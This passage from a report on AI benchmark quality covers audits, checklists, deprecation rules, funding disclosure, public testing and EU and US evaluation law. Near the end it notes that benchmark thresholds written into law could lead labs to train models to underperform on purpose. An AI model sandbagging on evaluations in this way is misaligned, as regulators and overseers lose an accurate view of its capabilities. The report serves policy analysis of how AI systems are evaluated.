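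To estimate value, the researchers used a survey of 1,500 workers, who rated how much they wanted AI to take over specific tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. The researchers then had a language model match each question in a standard collection of benchmarks, including MMLU, to the work activities it drew on most. Only 6% of the weighted matches were to activities where workers welcomed AI as both a replacement and an assistant, while between 27% and 29% were to activities where they wanted little or no AI.

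Mathematics questions did especially badly. For each of the 52 mathematics questions in a sample of 317, the researchers found a general-knowledge question that served workers' wishes at least as well on both measures and better on one. Several of labs' favourite tests in 2025 were mathematics contests, so this kind of weighting could noticeably change which models look best.

The study leaves out safety and the interests of patients, consumers and scientists, and its estimates of cost and noise come from models far smaller than frontier models. The researchers scored the questions separately for value, cost and noise, but left calculating the final weights to future work. Even with agreed weights, a lab could keep advertising the unweighted average if it looked better.

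### Checklists and audit trails

Another approach is to make benchmark makers' shortcomings more visible. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) drew up 46 good practices after reading earlier work and interviewing more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. They scored benchmarks 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each practice and published the results online. A low score could embarrass a maker or persuade users to choose another test.

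BetterBench assessed 24 benchmarks and treated an average score of 10 as reasonably good. GPQA scored 11.0, and MMLU scored lowest, at 5.5. Seventeen of the benchmarks came with no easy way to reproduce their original results. For 14, the makers had neither run the same model several times nor reported any uncertainty.

The checklist gives every practice equal weight, so a maker can earn as many points for providing a contact address as for involving experts in the subject. Reuel and colleagues admit that makers could exploit this, but argue that a benchmark with only the easy improvements is still better than one with none. A bigger limitation is that the checklist can't establish construct validity, which would take experts in each field.

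Researchers may not reward the improvements either. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the code for 31 safety benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024 would run. Only 39% had code that worked without changes, and quality didn't improve over the period. Benchmarks with working code received more citations, as did those by prominent researchers, but the study found no such link for code that met higher programming standards. With so few benchmarks, it could have missed a small effect. Still, makers who want citations seem to have good reason to get their code running but little reason to improve it further.

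Ganhotra wants a stricter rule for leaderboards and labs: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who published a score would have to explain how people had checked the benchmark, what they had removed, which hidden requirements remained and what they had done about leaked answers. If some tasks were more reliable than the rest, the publisher would also report a separate score for those. Labs would then find it harder to advertise a high score on a faulty test.

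OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro shows why the verdict on each task matters. OpenAI's engineers considered 482 of the 731 tasks sound, but OpenAI didn't publish which ones. The best model had solved 587 of all 731, so it could have solved anywhere from 70% to 100% of the sound tasks. With the list of broken tasks, anyone who had the model's result on each task could have calculated the exact figure.

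Ganhotra would apply the same rule to labs' own tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on its Expert-SWE (Internal) test, but gave no scores for rival companies' models and didn't explain how it had built or checked the test.

An audit trail might have little effect if readers ignore it. OpenAI and Anthropic already mention possible memorisation in notes to some of their coding scores, but still advertise those scores.

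### Credit for maintenance

Benchmark makers get most of their recognition when they publish a test, and many don't plan beyond that. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a review of 56 medical benchmarks, found that 45 had no clear maintenance plan and 35 had no public channel for feedback. It recommends that institutions host benchmarks and commit long-term money and technical staff to them. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) also rates most benchmarks poorly on longevity, and attributes this more to their makers' goals than to bad design.

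*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for describing AI tests, asks makers to state who will maintain a test, how they will track changes and what would make them reconsider it. Filling in the template takes little work, but maintaining the test still takes time and money. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) proposes public recognition for universities and companies that contribute tests, but does not specify who would maintain the tests or pay for the computing.

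Self-driving car researchers have the same problem with shared datasets. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) argues that maintenance and reports of failures should count as major contributions. It warns that a new website with ratings and download counts won't be enough unless conferences, journals and employers value the work too. A funder could also offer prizes for repairing old benchmarks, as SafeBench did for new ones. None of these proposals comes with evidence that more credit would keep benchmarks in good condition for longer.

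### Rules for retiring a test

Labs have little reason to give up a test they do well on, and makers may want to protect a benchmark that brings them recognition. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests that governments, industry groups or other outsiders should be able to declare a test obsolete.

They list seven grounds for doing so:

- Top models are close to the maximum score.
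- Models have memorised the answers.
- The mix of questions or answers lets models score well without the skill.
- Too many answers are wrong.
- The task no longer matters.
- The test rests on assumptions that no longer hold.
- The meaning of the task or its labels has changed.

To retire a benchmark, someone first assesses it, consulting its makers where possible. They then publish a report with an explanation of the problem, a recommended replacement and guidance on interpreting old scores. Finally, they notify users. Makers can appeal or offer to repair the test instead. In one of the invented scenarios, a government institute asks a university group to retire its chemistry test, but the group has run out of money and nobody replies, so the institute retires the test itself.

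San Joaquin and colleagues propose letting the EU's AI Office keep a list of obsolete tests for dangerous capabilities. Once the office listed a test, companies selling models in the EU would have to update their documents. This would put more pressure on labs than a paper criticizing the test does. However, the researchers set no numerical thresholds, so officials would have to decide how many wrong answers make a test obsolete.

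A recommended replacement can also go out of date quickly. In a sample report dated May 2025, San Joaquin and colleagues imagined an institution retiring parts of the original SWE-bench and directing users to SWE-bench Verified. Nine months later, OpenAI withdrew its support for Verified, but other developers kept using it. This suggests that a retirement notice needs some authority behind it to change what labs do.

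### Disclosure of money and private tests

Conferences and journals could require benchmark makers to name their funders and everyone who can see the questions. This would have helped Epoch AI, whose contract prevented it from naming OpenAI as FrontierMath's funder. If publication depended on disclosure, a lab that wanted a respected test would have to agree to be named. Contributors could also decide whether to work for that lab before they wrote any questions.

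A general request to declare conflicts of interest may not be enough, since the *Nature* paper on Humanity's Last Exam listed none even though Scale AI does business with developers. A specific question about sales to the companies whose models were tested would be harder to overlook.

Leaderboards could also publish how many versions of a model a lab tested privately. If Meta had to report that it chose the best of 27, readers would know to discount the rating. Capping the number of versions would help more. With three equally good versions, luck raises the best score by an average of only about 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 2.0 for 27. Labs could get around either rule by collecting votes on their own websites first, and a leaderboard that depends on labs for income may be reluctant to impose such rules.

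Reuel and colleagues suggest that government contracts could encourage standard reporting. An agency might buy only from companies that publish their results, including poor ones, on a common set of tests. This would give labs a commercial reason to disclose, but only if they wanted the contract.

### Testing by public bodies

Government testers can decide what to publish, instead of leaving that choice to companies. The US standards agency, NIST, runs a long-established test of face recognition software that any company can enter. It tests every entry on the same secret images and publishes a ranking and an analysis of the errors, including differences between demographic groups. Truong and colleagues attribute the test's credibility partly to NIST's having no commercial stake in the result, and report that governments and the industry use the test widely.

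Government testing would be harder with frontier models than with face recognition. A lab would have to either give the government a copy of its most valuable product or let testers send questions that the lab could record, and it might refuse to take part. Face recognition is also a narrower problem, since a tester usually knows whether two photographs show the same person, while people disagree about what a safe answer is.

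A public body can also choose weak tests. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, included both MMLU and GPQA in Inspect, its testing software. Reuel and colleagues worry that governments could draw misleading conclusions from tools like Inspect, because the two tests differ so much in quality.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on evaluation. Companies that offer general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, with an exemption for open-source models, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Under *Article 55*, companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

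A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose AI. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. American states have so far focused on requiring large developers to publish their own safety plans.

| Rule | Main duties on evaluation | Names a benchmark? |
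|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document testing; evaluate and attack models with systemic risk | No |
| EU code of practice | Test thoroughly for each systemic risk, normally with independent outside evaluators as well | No |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks; summarise the results and outsiders' role when releasing a model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan that covers how the developer assesses severe risks | No |

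These duties give labs a reason to test for dangers that customers don't ask about. But labs mostly choose the tests themselves, so a company can comply with an easy one. xAI's plan, for example, set a low bar for honesty on MASK. Much of the EU documentation goes to regulators, not the public, so it may do little to help buyers compare models.

The EU could still give a particular benchmark legal force. The European Commission's *Article 51* page says officials can use "indicators and benchmarks" to decide whether a model is capable enough to count as a systemic risk. A model also counts by default if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can add benchmarks to these criteria without passing a new law. If it did, labs would have an incentive to hold back a model's performance on the chosen benchmark, or train it to do badly, because a model that scored below the benchmark's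 threshold might escape the extra duties.

Lotfi and colleagues object that assumptions about evaluation become "an order of magnitude harder to revise" once they are written into law. They give no evidence for the size of the effect, but recent history supports the concern. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. Even under the Commission's faster procedure, a change must first be drafted, and the European Parliament and the Council then normally have three months to object. A regulator that had adopted SWE-bench Pro in the spring would probably have been requiring a discredited test by the autumn.

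Lawmakers have avoided this problem by requiring "state of the art" methods instead of particular tests, but this leaves labs free to choose which tests they run. A regulator could compromise by naming tests in guidance that expires after six months unless officials renew it. Labs would have to report comparable results while the guidance was in force, and a flawed test would lapse if nobody defended it. But the regulator would need staff who could find replacement tests every six months.
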